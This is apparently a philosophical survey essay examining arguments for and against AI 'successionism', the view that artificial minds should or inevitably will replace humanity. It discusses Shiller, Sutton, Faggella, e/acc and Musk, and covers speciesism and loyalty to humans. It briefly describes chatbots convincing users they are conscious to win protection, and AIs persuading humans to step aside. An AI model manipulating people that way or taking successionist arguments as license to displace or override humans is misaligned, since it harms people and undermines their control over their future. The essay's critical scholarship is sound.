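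A critic could answer that only benefits to particular individuals count. A vaccine helps children who will exist anyway, whereas machines created in place of those children do nothing for them. This is a real difference, and it would explain why people who want to help the next generation don't think of replacing it. But counting only these benefits makes it hard to say what is wrong with the dirty energy policy, since nobody born into the hotter world would have had a better life without the policy. Shiller thinks few people will accept that we owe the future so little. A more moderate critic could give some weight both to helping particular individuals and to creating beings who live better, which would weaken the case for replacement without removing it.

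Human enhancement is a stronger objection to his argument than his reply suggests. Suppose medicine could raise the quality of human lives from 50 to 75. Replacing those humans with machines at 80 would then gain 5 per life, not 30, and the Beneficence Principle applies only to great improvements. The fair comparison is with the best future humans could have, which may be much better than the present.

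Shiller answers that even perfected humans would need food, space and property, so the same resources would support more machines than humans. Suppose resources that would support ten billion enhanced humans, each with a welfare of 75, could support a hundred billion machines, each with a welfare of 80. On the total view, the machine future is worth 8 trillion and the human one 750 billion. But most of that gap comes from the ninety billion extra lives, which don't make the world better if neutrality is true. If enhancement works well, the argument for replacement therefore depends mostly on the value of adding lives, which Shiller had hoped not to have to defend.

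*Eigenism* (2026) criticizes a cruder version of the argument, in which a larger number of merely contented digital minds replace people with deeply fulfilled lives. This version applies Parfit's repugnant conclusion to digital minds. Shiller's thesis doesn't cover this case, because it requires the successors to live significantly better than humans.

*Eigenism* proposes an alternative that would affect him, though. It gives most weight to individuals who bring something irreplaceable to a community, and values new lives by how they would relate to the "pattern" that already exists. A vast number of generic machines might add very little to that pattern. Machines that continued human science and had human friends might add a great deal, although the humans' own contributions would still be missing. So this reply is strongest against replacement by beings with no connection to human communities.

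### What it would cost the living

The Beneficence Principle requires sacrifices only when the loss is "comparatively" low, so its implications depend on what the loss is compared with. If replacement made each generation of ten billion better off by 30 units per life, for a thousand generations, the total gain would be 300 trillion units. If each of the eight billion people now alive lost 20 units, a severe loss, the total loss would be 160 billion units, less than a thousandth of the gain. By that comparison, the loss would be low even if people now alive had miserable final decades.

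Shiller evidently means something stricter, because he says that humans would have to be able to go extinct "in relative comfort". He thinks they could, since the last humans would have the company of one another and of their artificial progeny. Scheffler doubts how far a new species could console them, which counts against Shiller's claim.

Danaher adapts Scheffler's asteroid example to try to show that artificial successors could console us. He imagines that the next generation consists entirely of machines with values and hopes like ours, and that a catastrophe, perhaps a computer virus, will destroy them thirty days after your death. He expects this to cause as much despair as the original story, and concludes that we could be as invested in an artificial future as in a human one.

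The example shows that we might care very much about such machines, but it does not show that they would make up for the absence of humans. People would also be dismayed to learn that every whale would die thirty days after their own deaths, but nobody would conclude from this that whales could replace their grandchildren.

Danaher's proposal is much more cautious than Shiller's. He wants people to start building artificial offspring but not to stop having biological children. He also thinks the machines' abilities should be within the normal human range or slightly beyond it, because otherwise they might not care about human projects. This is a problem for Shiller, because the best life for an artificial being might involve no interest in novels, football or history. If designers aimed only at well-being, the successors they created might give the last humans little comfort. Making the successors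 more like us might mean giving up some of the gain in well-being.

### Where critics can disagree

Shiller remarks that readers may take his argument as a *reductio* of its assumptions, a demonstration that they lead to an unacceptable conclusion and so cannot all be true. He suggests three claims that a sceptic might reject.

Sceptics could deny that artificial minds are possible, or that anyone could know they had been created. Shiller finds both doubts reasonable, especially the second, for which he cites the philosopher Jesse Prinz. But he calls this a precarious position for anyone who strongly dislikes his conclusion, since a better theory of the mind might overturn it. Sceptics could also deny that we owe much to future generations, which he considers extreme, or hold that humans have some value that successors couldn't replace. The obvious candidate is naturalness, but Shiller thinks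 treating it as a chief virtue would be ad hoc.

Finneron-Burns develops the last of these options. She presents Shiller's thesis as one version of what follows if we value humanity only for what it can do. She replies with the appeal to human kinship, which she bases on Bernard Williams's distinction between what matters to the cosmos and what matters to us. Shiller would class this appeal with bias in favour of one's own sex or race, and that charge needs a separate answer.

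She concludes that it is "no better" for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct. This claim is stronger than she needs, because someone can think that happy machines would be good to leave behind and still deny that they would make up for the loss of humanity.

Cohen's point about cherishing supports that more modest position. On this view, we can compare the welfare of humans and machines, but the result doesn't settle whether to give up something we already cherish. Shiller mentions people's "understandable attachment" to their species, but treats it as a preference that needs a weighty justification.

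Cohen's defenders still have to weigh that attachment against the machines' welfare, and Fanciullo thinks nobody can plausibly resolve that sort of conflict. Shiller avoids the conflict only by giving the attachment almost no weight, and he doesn't show that this is the right weight.

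## Humanity as a stage in a larger process

Shiller's case for replacement depends on how well humans and machines would live. Others who welcome AI successors say less about well-being. They see humanity as one stage in a process that began long before humans existed, and they think humanity's worth lies in what it gives rise to, such as greater intelligence, more complexity or the spread of life through the galaxy.

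Sigal Samuel, who wrote about AI successionists in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), describes them as people who consider AI "our rightful heir" and the next step in cosmic evolution (quoted in Torres, *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, 2026). They believe AIs could become morally superior to humans, so they think it is wrong to hold AIs back or even to align them with human values. They would hand over the world to AIs even if humans then died out.

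Humanity can be a stage in a larger process and still be valuable for its own sake. Childhood is a stage on the way to adulthood, but parents don't value a five-year-old only for the adult she will become. Successionists must also argue that humanity matters mainly for what comes after it.

They also tend to conflate three claims: that AI will succeed humanity, that evolution is heading that way, and that the result would be good. A linguist studying a language with forty elderly speakers can easily separate such claims. She may predict that the language will die out and see this as part of a trend, since large languages have been displacing small ones for centuries, but still think the loss is terrible and work to record the last speakers.

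### Sutton on succession

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn by trial and error, thinks succession is inevitable. He gave his reasons in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel:

1. Nobody speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
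3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence, which far exceeds it.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that either AI or humans augmented by AI will succeed us.

The lack of a world consensus makes it harder to stop AI development, but not impossible. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, though they agreed on very little else. The argument's last step, that power will pass to something more intelligent, is plausible if the gap in intelligence resembles the one between humans and chimpanzees, but among humans the most intelligent people rarely govern. Even if every step is right, the argument shows only that power will change hands. Humans could still survive under AI direction, and the augmented humans could be our own grandchildren.

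Sutton grants that succession could turn out well or badly, so he offers separate reasons for welcoming it. People have tried for thousands of years to understand their own minds, and he thinks building intelligent machines would be a great success in that effort. He also asks us to take "the point of view of the universe". Dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things are replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, can have an intelligent child without knowing what intelligence is. A new stage would begin with machines that people design and that go on to design other machines. Sutton thinks humans should be proud of starting it.

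Today's AI fits this story badly. Engineers train large neural networks on huge amounts of data and understand only part of what goes on inside them. The networks are also easy to copy, so they match Sutton's description of a replicator. Better theory might make them easier to understand, but a new stage isn't necessarily a better one. For example, the stars burning out will be an enormous transition, yet nobody would be proud of having hastened it.

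In *The future of AI*, a talk abstract, Sutton suggests that AI is an unavoidable new stage in the universe's history, and infers that people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". Courage is a good response to anything inevitable, including one's own death, but pride makes sense only if the thing is good, and its being inevitable doesn't show that it is. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he called the outcome an "unalloyed good" on another occasion, which is hard to reconcile with what he told Patel about bad outcomes.

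Sutton told Patel that it seems to be our choice whether to regard AIs as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified. Patel replied that a sense of kinship wouldn't be enough to decide this, because Nazis were human too, and anyone who learned that the next generation would be Nazis would worry about handing them power. Sutton answered that he is open to change because he finds the present state of the world "pretty bad". Patel pointed out that a Russian who was tired of the tsar still had reason to ask what kind of change would follow.

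Sutton also wants change to be voluntary. This is hard to reconcile with his forecast that AI succession is inevitable, which relies on humanity's inability to decide things together. Suppose nine people in ten welcomed AI successors. The other 800 million would have the change imposed on them unless they could block it, and if they could, it would not be inevitable.

One of his reasons does concern value. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves, and that in some contexts people should regard them more as citizens than as tools. If such AIs are moral patients, this is a serious reason to give them rights. But giving them rights doesn't require humanity to disappear, since humans and AIs could live alongside each other.

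### Faggella's worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs the AI research and publishing firm Emerj, expects humanity to "fade out" soon after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do any cognitive task a human can. He told technology podcast hosts Sutner and Ajao that people won't have much control over this but might arrange "a nice way of bowing out". He cares that the "torch of life" stays alight, carried by a post-human intelligence that could populate galaxies and perhaps escape into other dimensions.

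He calls an AI fit to carry it a "worthy successor". Such an AI would be more capable, more intelligent and better able to survive than all of humanity, and would "(subsequently)" have more moral value. According to a WIRED report that the Center for Genetics and Society excerpts, he thinks the "moral aim" of advanced AI should be to produce a mind so wise and capable that people would gladly let it, instead of humanity, decide how life develops.

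The word "subsequently" suggests that moral value follows from the other qualities, but among humans it doesn't. Doctors don't treat the cleverest patient first, and a champion swimmer's life isn't worth more than that of someone in a wheelchair. The ability to survive is an even worse guide to moral value, since bacteria are much better at surviving than pandas.

Faggella might answer that differences between species are another matter. He has written of a successor "above man as man is above rodents", a phrase that Jan Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. Most philosophers hold that nothing matters more than a human being, as Eric Schwitzgebel notes in *Superhuman Moral Standing*, and they speak of "full moral status" as though no higher status were possible. Perhaps any being that can reason and care about its own future has full status, and greater intelligence adds nothing.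 If a higher status is possible, Faggella still has to show that meeting his criteria confers it. He would also need a reason why the successor should replace humanity, because people who think a human matters far more than a mouse don't usually conclude that mice should die out.

His appeal to what people would gladly prefer avoids some of these problems, because a cruel or empty machine would presumably fail that test. But the test depends on standards that he has to supply. Scott Alexander proposes some in Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?*, where he considers whether successors would be conscious, be distinct individuals, and have art, philosophy and curiosity. A machine could be more capable and intelligent than humans, and outlast them, without being conscious or caring about art.

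An AI could also pass Faggella's test and keep humans alive. Someone who gladly lets a wise AI direct the future may expect it to look after people, which would make the outcome a handover of control. One guest on his podcast, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, interprets the successor as a wiser civilisation that uses AI to think more clearly, according to Faggella's *A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization is the "Successor"*. Another, the cosmologist Brian Thomas Swimme, starts from the claim that humanity is not the centre of value, according to Faggella's *Life Is Bigger Than Humanity*. That claim is compatible with wanting humans to survive, just as people can admit that their family isn't the centre of the universe and still object to losing it.

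Faggella told WIRED that a 2025 symposium on the worthy successor was about the "posthuman transition" and not about AI that remains humanity's tool forever. Samuel reports that at an invitation-only symposium on the same subject, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, said that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing and that this option was available. Carson was therefore rejecting the forecast of a posthuman transition as well as the ideal. In its summary of Samuel's article, Vox calls for "a new humanism" to oppose the successionists.

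### The thermodynamic argument

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is a movement to advance technology as fast as possible. One of its founders, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, writes as "Beff Jezos". In a statement of principles that Kulveit quotes, he appeals to *dissipative adaptation*, the physicist Jeremy England's idea that matter with a steady supply of energy may rearrange itself so that it absorbs more of that energy and gives off more heat. Verdon infers that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and turns it into entropy. He says one goal of e/acc is to help accelerate this process.

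The word "exponentially" refers to a result in physics, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. In simplified form, for a small system in surroundings at a steady temperature, it is:

P(process) / P(reverse process) = e^(W/kT)

Here W is the energy the process dissipates, T is the temperature and k is a constant. If W is ten times kT, the process is e¹⁰, or about 22,000, times as likely as its reverse. For a dropped egg the ratio is far larger, which is why broken eggs don't reassemble themselves.

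But this compares a process with the same process run backwards. Verdon needs to compare different futures, such as one in which machines spread through the galaxy and one in which people stay on Earth. England's work extends the mathematics to different outcomes, but their relative likelihood then also depends on how easily matter can get into each arrangement. No law guarantees that the future with the most dissipation will happen.

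The physics also gives no reason to want such a future. A burning library turns free energy into entropy much faster than a library full of readers. Verdon could reply that readers may one day build power stations around stars and so dissipate far more energy in the long run. That would give a believer in his principle a reason to spare the library, but it would make reading valuable only as a way of using up energy, when most people would say that energy is valuable because it lets them do things like read.

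### From what will happen to what is good

The philosopher David Hume observed that writers often move from claims about what is to claims about what ought to be without explaining the step. Successionists can explain it only by adding a premise about value, and the simplest such premises are implausible.

| Inference | Premise it needs | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Succession will happen, so it is good | Whatever is inevitable is good | Everyone will die |
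| Evolution leads to succession, so it is good | What evolution produces later is better | Evolution also produces new parasites |
| Successors would be more intelligent, so they would be better | More intelligence always makes the world better | A brilliant torturer is worse than a stupid one |
| Evolution has been heading towards succession, so it will happen | Nothing will interrupt the trend | People might decide not to build successors |

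The last inference is a forecast, so it requires evidence that the trend will continue but no premise about value. Trends in evolution often stop. For example, dinosaurs dominated the land for more than a hundred million years, until an asteroid impact ended their dominance.

A better premise is that the successors would have more of something with final value, such as happiness or understanding, and that this gain would outweigh whatever would be lost if humanity ended. The conclusion follows from that premise without any appeal to the four stages of the universe or the laws of thermodynamics. If successors would live so well that humans should make way for them, this would be true even if evolution had been heading somewhere else. The argument is then the same as Shiller's, or a perfectionist version of it that counts achievements instead of welfare.

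Someone could hold that the process as a whole is valuable for its own sake, in the way that a story is more than a collection of scenes. Humanity would then be an early stage, and the whole would be worse if it ended there. This premise is coherent, and it differs from Shiller's in treating development as valuable, not just good lives. But it leaves open which continuation would be better. Humans could also continue the process, without dying out, by curing their diseases, growing wiser and exploring the galaxy.

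The forecast can still affect what people should do. If a town will certainly flood, its residents should move the hospital uphill. Likewise, if AI will inevitably take over, it makes sense to work on what kind of AI it will be. Faggella's hope for a nice way of bowing out is reasonable on that assumption, but inevitability wouldn't make the takeover good.

### Who counts as a successionist

Torres thinks "AI successionism" is a misleading term because it describes only one group of the people who want posthumans to take over. This group wants autonomous machines, built from scratch, to displace humanity. Others want to become posthuman themselves through enhancement, merging with machines or uploading their minds, and many of them strongly object to successionism. Torres fears that readers of Samuel's article, or of a similar one by the statistician Olle Häggström, will think successionists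 are the only people who want posthumans to take over.

Torres gives the example of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who has argued that "we" can survive superintelligence only by merging with machines, and who signed up with a company that hopes to digitise his brain. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits, though he also warns of risks. Torres accepts that Amodei would probably never say in public that the species should die out.

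Torres uses the term "coexistence view" for wanting posthumans to exist without wanting humans to disappear. Writing in Truthdig, Torres doubts that humans would last long beside posthumans. Even if that forecast is correct, it doesn't show that people who hope for coexistence favour extinction. They may simply be mistaken about what will happen, as an engineer might be if she built a motorway believing that the local hedgehogs would survive.

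Torres distinguishes sharply between the two groups, although Sutton's forecast covers both independent AIs and augmented humans. The distinction is worth keeping because, if uploading preserves the person, people who upload themselves continue to exist, whereas people displaced by independent machines do not.

### Why the idea spreads

Kulveit asks why people are drawn to successionism, the belief that AI is humanity's glorious and inevitable heir, leaving aside whether the belief is true. He begins with the strain of working on AI while knowing the arguments that it could kill everyone. A researcher in that position wants to think of herself as a good person. She may also be sad that machines will outdo her, dread a catastrophe, want to be on the winning side, and believe from long experience that technology makes life better. Successionism relieves all of this at once because it lets her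 see her work as heroic and the future as good.

Kulveit thinks people will build such beliefs from existing ideas, such as disgust at human cruelty, the fight against prejudice, and the notion that AIs are our children. He adds that AI chatbots may spread some of these ideas, since a chatbot that convinces its users it is conscious can gain their protection.

This explanation is plausible, but he supports it with quotations rather than data. He expects the tension to be greatest among people closest to AI development, which a survey could test. He also admits that people can relieve the tension in other ways, such as deciding that the risk is small or that it is better for responsible people to build AI first. The tension therefore doesn't explain why someone would choose successionism in particular. One of his examples, from the investor Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, even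 counts against his explanation, since Andreessen insists that humans will always be the masters of technology.

A reader of Kulveit's essay objected that it is bad form to explain opponents' beliefs psychologically before answering their arguments, and that someone could write much the same essay about the AI safety movement. Explaining why a belief spreads doesn't show that it is false. A nervous passenger may believe that planes rarely crash because the thought is comforting, but the belief is still true. The explanation can, however, make a belief's popularity weaker evidence that it is true. If AI researchers would find successionism attractive whether or not it was true, the fact that some of them accept it is little evidence for it.

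Kulveit also argues directly against the view. Most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacement would probably require force or trickery. An AI's skill at persuading people to step aside need not involve any knowledge of what is right. He also accuses successionists of defending the modest claim that some kind of succession might someday be desirable, then treating it as support for the much bolder claim that whatever succession we are likely to get will be good.

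His best argument is for waiting. Humans could become much wiser, individually and together, before deciding whether to hand over the world, and a mistaken handover might be impossible to undo. Even someone who cares only about filling the galaxy with intelligence should find this persuasive, since Bostrom's point that delay loses very little compared with a permanent mistake applies here too.

### The biological bootloader

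In August 2014 Elon Musk tweeted that he hoped humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that this was "increasingly probable". A boot loader is a small program that loads a computer's main operating system at startup and then has nothing more to do. In *The Silicon Man* (Arena Magazine, March 2026), Ginevra Davis traces Musk's worry to a 2012 meeting with Demis Hassabis, who ran the AI company DeepMind. Musk said that a colony on Mars would save humanity if disaster struck Earth. Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligence could follow people there.

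Musk repeated the prediction in April 2025, this time without saying that he hoped it was wrong. Davis interprets the tweet as coming from a man who had given up, but also finds in it something like awe at a cosmic process in which humanity plays a small but essential part. Davis thinks humans can probably do nothing to ensure that superintelligence goes well for them, because by definition it will act in ways they can't conceive of. That doesn't follow, because a beginner who can't predict a grandmaster's moves can still predict who will win. Similarly, people who managed to build a superintelligence that cared about them could be confident of the result without foreseeing its methods.

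Davis also says that if Musk is right, producing superintelligence would be humanity's primary purpose and the reason humans exist. Sutton likewise says that part of humans' role in the universe is to create intelligent machines, according to BetaKit's *Richard Sutton warns against “centralized control” of AI regulation based on fear*. But being necessary for something doesn't make producing it your purpose. If a woman's grandparents met on a train, she owes her existence to the railway, yet nobody built the railway to produce her. Davis argues that being a bootloader needn't be bad, citing the immigrants who came to Ellis Island. Those immigrants made other people's lives possible, but they also had lives of their own in America, whereas a bootloader has nothing left to do once the main program is running.

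By October 2026 Musk suggested that humanity might succeed by spreading superintelligence beyond Earth, though he still warned about the dangers of AI, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) reported. He now saw an outcome he had once hoped to avoid as a possible form of success, although his forecast had hardly changed in twelve years and did not itself require the new assessment.

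Musk qualified this in a podcast interview for Tablet magazine, released on 1 December 2026 and translated into Chinese in Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). He expects digital intelligence to exceed biological intelligence by a factor of millions or more, but he doesn't think humans should give way to it. He wants humans to remain as a last safeguard, because they are adaptable and nobody yet knows how robust digital minds are. His favourite future is the one in Iain Banks's *Culture* novels, where superintelligent machines look after people and help them flourish.

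As a safeguard, humans have instrumental value, which they would lose if the machines proved robust. Musk's wider philosophy seems to make humans just as replaceable. He says the meaning of life is to expand consciousness until we can ask the right questions about the universe, and conscious machines might do that better. Yet he describes his own aim as extending *human* consciousness as far as possible, and in the same interview he recalled reacting strongly when a friend seemed not to care whether it survived.

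At his birthday party in Napa Valley, Elon Musk told his friend Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, that they had to make sure humans still existed in the future, and not only machine consciousness. Page called him a speciesist, and Musk asked which team Page was on. Musk says the exchange finally led him to start OpenAI as a counterweight to Google. He had sided with humans because he was one of them, without arguing that they were wiser, happier or more useful than machines would be.

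## Loyalty to humans and the charge of speciesism

The philosopher Bernard Williams ends *The Human Prejudice* with a question similar to the one Musk asked Page: "Which side are you on?" Williams thought it is acceptable to favour humans because they are human, without believing that they are better than other creatures. Critics call this speciesism because it gives some beings' interests more weight based on species, much as racism does based on race.

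### Important to us

Williams denies that there is any cosmic point of view from which some things matter and others don't. Firefighters who do everything they can to rescue people from a burning building needn't believe that humans have a special place in the universe. In his view, human beings are "more important to us", as we would expect given that we are human.

A critic will answer that "they're human" is no better a reason than "they're white". Williams replies that racists and sexists have seldom relied on such a bare reason. When they had to justify themselves, they claimed that black people or women were less intelligent or less moral, which was false and convenient. People who rescue humans from a fire give no reason beyond "they're human" and don't seem to need one.

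Williams admits that, despite this difference, favouring humans could still be a prejudice. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objects that a racist could also drop the excuses and simply appeal to race. Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, replies that Williams was describing how these prejudices have worked, not how they must work. That is a fair reading of Williams, but it doesn't answer Savulescu's moral point, because a racist without excuses would still be wrong.

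Williams has a better argument, which concerns what his critics would substitute for being human. Peter Singer, the best-known critic of speciesism, proposes features such as self-awareness and rationality. Williams asks why those should count if being human doesn't. If critics answer that we value these features, we value humans too. If they answer that the universe is simply better for containing them, they are relying on the cosmic point of view again.

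This shows that Singer's features have no deeper foundation than loyalty does. But they have the advantage of helping explain what a being stands to lose. Someone who can think about next year loses their plans by dying, whatever their species.

Williams also attacks the ideal of an impartial observer who takes on all the suffering in the world equally. He thinks anyone who really did this, even for a few seconds, would want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu object that he leaves out happiness, and Grau answers that no sane person could bear so much suffering, whatever joys came with it. But people can be impartial without feeling everything others feel, as when a nurse treats patients in order of need.

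### The benevolent aliens

Williams imagines that aliens arrive who are kind, reasonable and much better than humans at running peaceful societies. They have learned that too much attachment to one's own species or culture leads to conflict, so they propose to painlessly remove humans' prejudices and some of their cultural peculiarities. Some humans collaborate, while others organise to resist under the banner "Defend humanity". Williams compares the resisters to Basques defending their identity against a group that wants to absorb them. He thinks loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea that people already have but seldom spell out, because no other creature on Earth can appeal to its own species in reply.

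In the last version of the story, the aliens study human history and conclude that this part of the universe will never improve until humans are gone. Williams thinks that if people with impartial principles were reluctant to go, they couldn't be sure their reluctance wasn't one more self-serving prejudice. He doesn't say the aliens would be right, or that everyone with such principles would have to agree with them.

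Singer answered Williams's closing question with "I'm on the side that does what is right." He finds it far-fetched that a fair-minded judge could see no alternative to removing humanity, but if there were none, he would reject the tribal instinct to resist. Savulescu suggests that self-interest could justify resisting even when doing so violates one's moral duty. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams was asking whether an impartial morality could support the resisters.

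Principles that both species share can justify human resistance if they include rights, because killing people who want to live violates a right that the aliens could claim for themselves. Loyalty is needed only when the aliens are not violent. If they only asked humans to have no more children and leave them the planet, much as Shiller asks humans to make way for machines, neither refusing nor agreeing would violate anyone's rights. Someone who refused because they wanted there to be more humans would be relying on loyalty, or on the final value that Frick finds in humanity.

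Even then, which side someone is on doesn't settle what they should do. A man whose brother wants him to lie to the police has a reason to help, but the lie may still be wrong.

### Preferring one's own

Nina Panickssery (2025) gives a more personal version of the position in *Why I am not a successionist*. She agrees that a definition of value that required biological humans would be hard to justify. She opposes replacement because of "a preference toward my own kind". She wouldn't kill or sterilise members of her family so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she takes the same attitude to humanity.

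Philosophers call this kind of reason *agent-relative*, because it depends on who has it. Panickssery says in a comment that she values her family more than yours, but that it would be weird to say you should also value her family more. Frick's reason is *agent-neutral*, because it applies to everyone. On Panickssery's view, a visitor from another planet needn't care whether humanity lasts, and conscious machines might have an equally good reason to prefer machines. So loyalty can explain why humans should want humanity to last, but humans couldn't use it to persuade a superintelligence to keep them. Still, Panickssery expects most humans to share her preference, which would let them act on it together.

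Her family example proves less than it seems to. Most people wouldn't kill or sterilise strangers to make room for better ones either, so the violence accounts for much of the horror. In a gentler case, your sister decides not to have children and gives the money she saves to a stranger, who raises a happier child than hers would have been. You might be glad for the stranger and still wish you had a niece, and few people would condemn that wish.

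Panickssery also describes her preference as biologically hardwired. One commenter replied that they had a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose them, and worked hard to sideline it. Biology may explain why people have a preference, but they still have to decide whether to endorse it. Most people endorse love of family when they think about it, which supports her comparison better than biology does.

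Another commenter argued that anyone who is happy for their grandchildren to replace them is already a successionist of a kind. Panickssery does accept very gradual change, like the evolution of apes into humans, if each generation gives rise to the next and endorses it. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over. Her loyalty seems to follow descent more than species, since a different species replaces the original in both cases.

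Savulescu imagines that half the people around us turn out to be made of silicon. We probably wouldn't be very bothered, and he concludes that species isn't what matters to us. Grau concludes instead that we would go on thinking of these people as human, because the everyday idea of a human being doesn't depend on a genetic code. This answer defends loyalty to humans but makes it harder to say who the loyalty covers. If silicon neighbours can be "one of us", perhaps machines that people have raised and lived beside can be too. Loyalty would then give no reason to keep such machines from inheriting the future.

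### The charge at full strength

Singer argues that racism is wrong because racists give less weight to some people's interests based on the group they belong to. If two people have equally bad toothaches, their race can't make one toothache matter less. Singer applies the same principle, the equal consideration of interests, to other species. A pig has no interest in voting, so it doesn't need the vote, but its pain counts for as much as equal pain in a human.

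Pointing to human intelligence doesn't answer the charge of speciesism, because newborn babies and some people with severe brain damage can't reason better than a pig. Anyone who would protect them and not the pig must be basing that choice on something other than the ability to reason. Conscious machines would make the charge harder to answer, because they might match humans in every ability that people have used to rank themselves above animals. If a machine can suffer, love its friends and dread being switched off, the fact that it isn't human doesn't explain why its suffering should count for less.

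One of Williams's replies to the charge would also fail for machines. He thinks favouring humans over animals differs from racism partly because animals can't ask for a justification, so the only question about them is how humans should treat them. Machines could ask for one, and Williams sees that this would matter. He says that a human who thought the only question about his imagined aliens was how to treat them would have seriously underestimated the problem.

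Matthew Barnett uses "human species preservationism" to mean caring about the survival of the species over and above the lives and preferences of people alive now. He calls this view speciesist because it denies, even in principle, that a civilisation of unaligned AIs, which don't try to do what humans want, could be equally valuable. That criticism doesn't apply to Panickssery's position. He can concede that the AIs' civilisation might be just as valuable and still favour humans, just as a father can admit that other people's children matter as much as his own and still pay only for his own child's piano lessons.

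Barnett also objects that the view could harm living people. A species preservationist could accept a hundred-year delay in curing ageing, and so billions of early deaths, to make extinction one percentage point less likely. With eight billion people alive, that reduction would save about 80 million of them on average, so anyone loyal to the people themselves should think the delay a terrible choice. Accepting it would be like making your children miserable so that the family name would last. But a supporter of the total view could accept the same delay for the sake of future lives, at least if extinction would leave nobody behind, so the criticism doesn't apply only to people who favour their own species.

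### Family, race and nation

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2016), in *Partiality for Humanity and Enhancement*, ask what makes some partiality permissible. Suppose you can save either your brother or two strangers from drowning. Most people think you may save your brother. But if the one person were a stranger of your own race, your shared race would not justify letting the other two drown.

The philosopher John Cottingham distinguishes partiality towards family from racism by what people need in order to flourish. He argues that any plausible account of a good human life includes special concern for some people, such as family, whereas the evidence suggests that societies do better without racial favouritism. Pugh and colleagues worry that, on this account, racism would become acceptable if it turned out to help people flourish. They find it more promising to say that justified partiality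 requires a relationship that is valuable for its own sake.

Pugh and colleagues suggest that humans have such a relationship through a shared history, since only humans took part in the history through which they developed the abilities that set them apart from other animals. They test how much this matters by imagining two fires. In the first, you can save either a permanently unconscious human or a benevolent extraterrestrial with all the mental capacities of a person, and they think you must save the extraterrestrial. In the second, the human is also a person, and they think it is plausible that you may save the human. Partiality can thus justify favoring the human when both are persons and everything else is equal, but they think it may not justify much more.

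McMahan (2005) argues in *Our Fellow Creatures* that belonging to the human species isn't enough to give anyone a higher moral status than animals. Elsewhere he has allowed that sharing a species might be a special relation like kinship, but he thinks it would then justify doing only "marginally more" for humans. He says it could hardly matter more than belonging to the same race, because that is a similar biological relation.

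Shared history doesn't distinguish species from race as clearly as Pugh and colleagues' argument requires. Members of a persecuted minority also share a history, and many people admire their loyalty to one another. Williams notes that critically minded people tend to approve of such loyalty in subordinate groups and oppose it in dominant ones. By that standard, loyalty to humans looks bad while humans dominate every other species, and would look better if machines came to dominate humans.

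Loyalty to humanity may be more like loyalty to a nation than loyalty to a family or a race. In *The justification of national partiality*, Hurka asks whether national loyalty is more like family loyalty or racial loyalty. He says the answer depends on which special relations justify caring more about someone, and how far those relations hold between compatriots. Most compatriots never meet, but they share a history and institutions. Many people think a government may build schools for its own citizens first, but few think it may seize a neighbouring country's harvest to feed them. If loyalty to humans works in the same way, it is more defensible than racism but much weaker than love for a brother.

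### What loyalty permits

Defending human lives hardly requires partiality. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander imagines conscious, advanced aliens who plan to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. He argues that calling the human resistance speciesist would be like calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. An impartial bystander could side with the victims in both cases.

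Declining to create successors is also fairly easy to defend. As a commenter on Panickssery's post observed, AIs that don't exist yet have no preferences to frustrate. Stopping other people from creating conscious machines is harder to defend. If they could do it safely, their neighbours wouldn't obviously have the authority to forbid it just because they are fond of humans.

Loyalty to humans justifies less once the machines exist. A mother may leave all her money to her children, but if she is a judge, she mustn't favour them in a dispute over land. Laws about whether machines can own property, or when someone may switch them off, are more like the judge's ruling than the mother's will. Humans could perhaps favour human causes when giving away their own wealth, but loyalty wouldn't entitle them to enslave machines.

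Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares oppose replacement without appealing to loyalty. In *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they say they care about minds of every kind and would feel betrayed if humans created machines that think and feel and then treated them cruelly. They oppose rushing to build superintelligence because they expect it to kill everyone and leave a future that would be terrible even by standards that give no priority to humans. Their objection depends on that forecast, whereas Panickssery would object even if the successors were happy.

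### An enclave and a city

Suppose one power station supplies both an enclave of 10,000 humans and a city of one million machines. The machines are as conscious as the humans, and their lives are as good. An earthquake damages the station, and the human engineer on duty can supply only one of the two places. Everyone in the other will die, and the machines have no backup copies. Plenty of humans live elsewhere, so the species isn't in danger.

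If every life counts equally, the engineer should save the machines, who outnumber the humans by a hundred to one. If loyalty only breaks ties, she should save the machines even if there are just 10,001 of them. If loyalty makes each human count for 10% more, the 10,000 people in the enclave count as 11,000, still far fewer than the million machines. Saving the enclave would be right only if one human counted for more than a hundred machines. The pier example suggests that a brother may count for more than two strangers, but many people would hesitate if there were a hundred strangers, and the people in the enclave are strangers to the engineer too. If her own children lived there, we might forgive her for saving them, but because we sympathize with a parent's love rather than with loyalty to humans.

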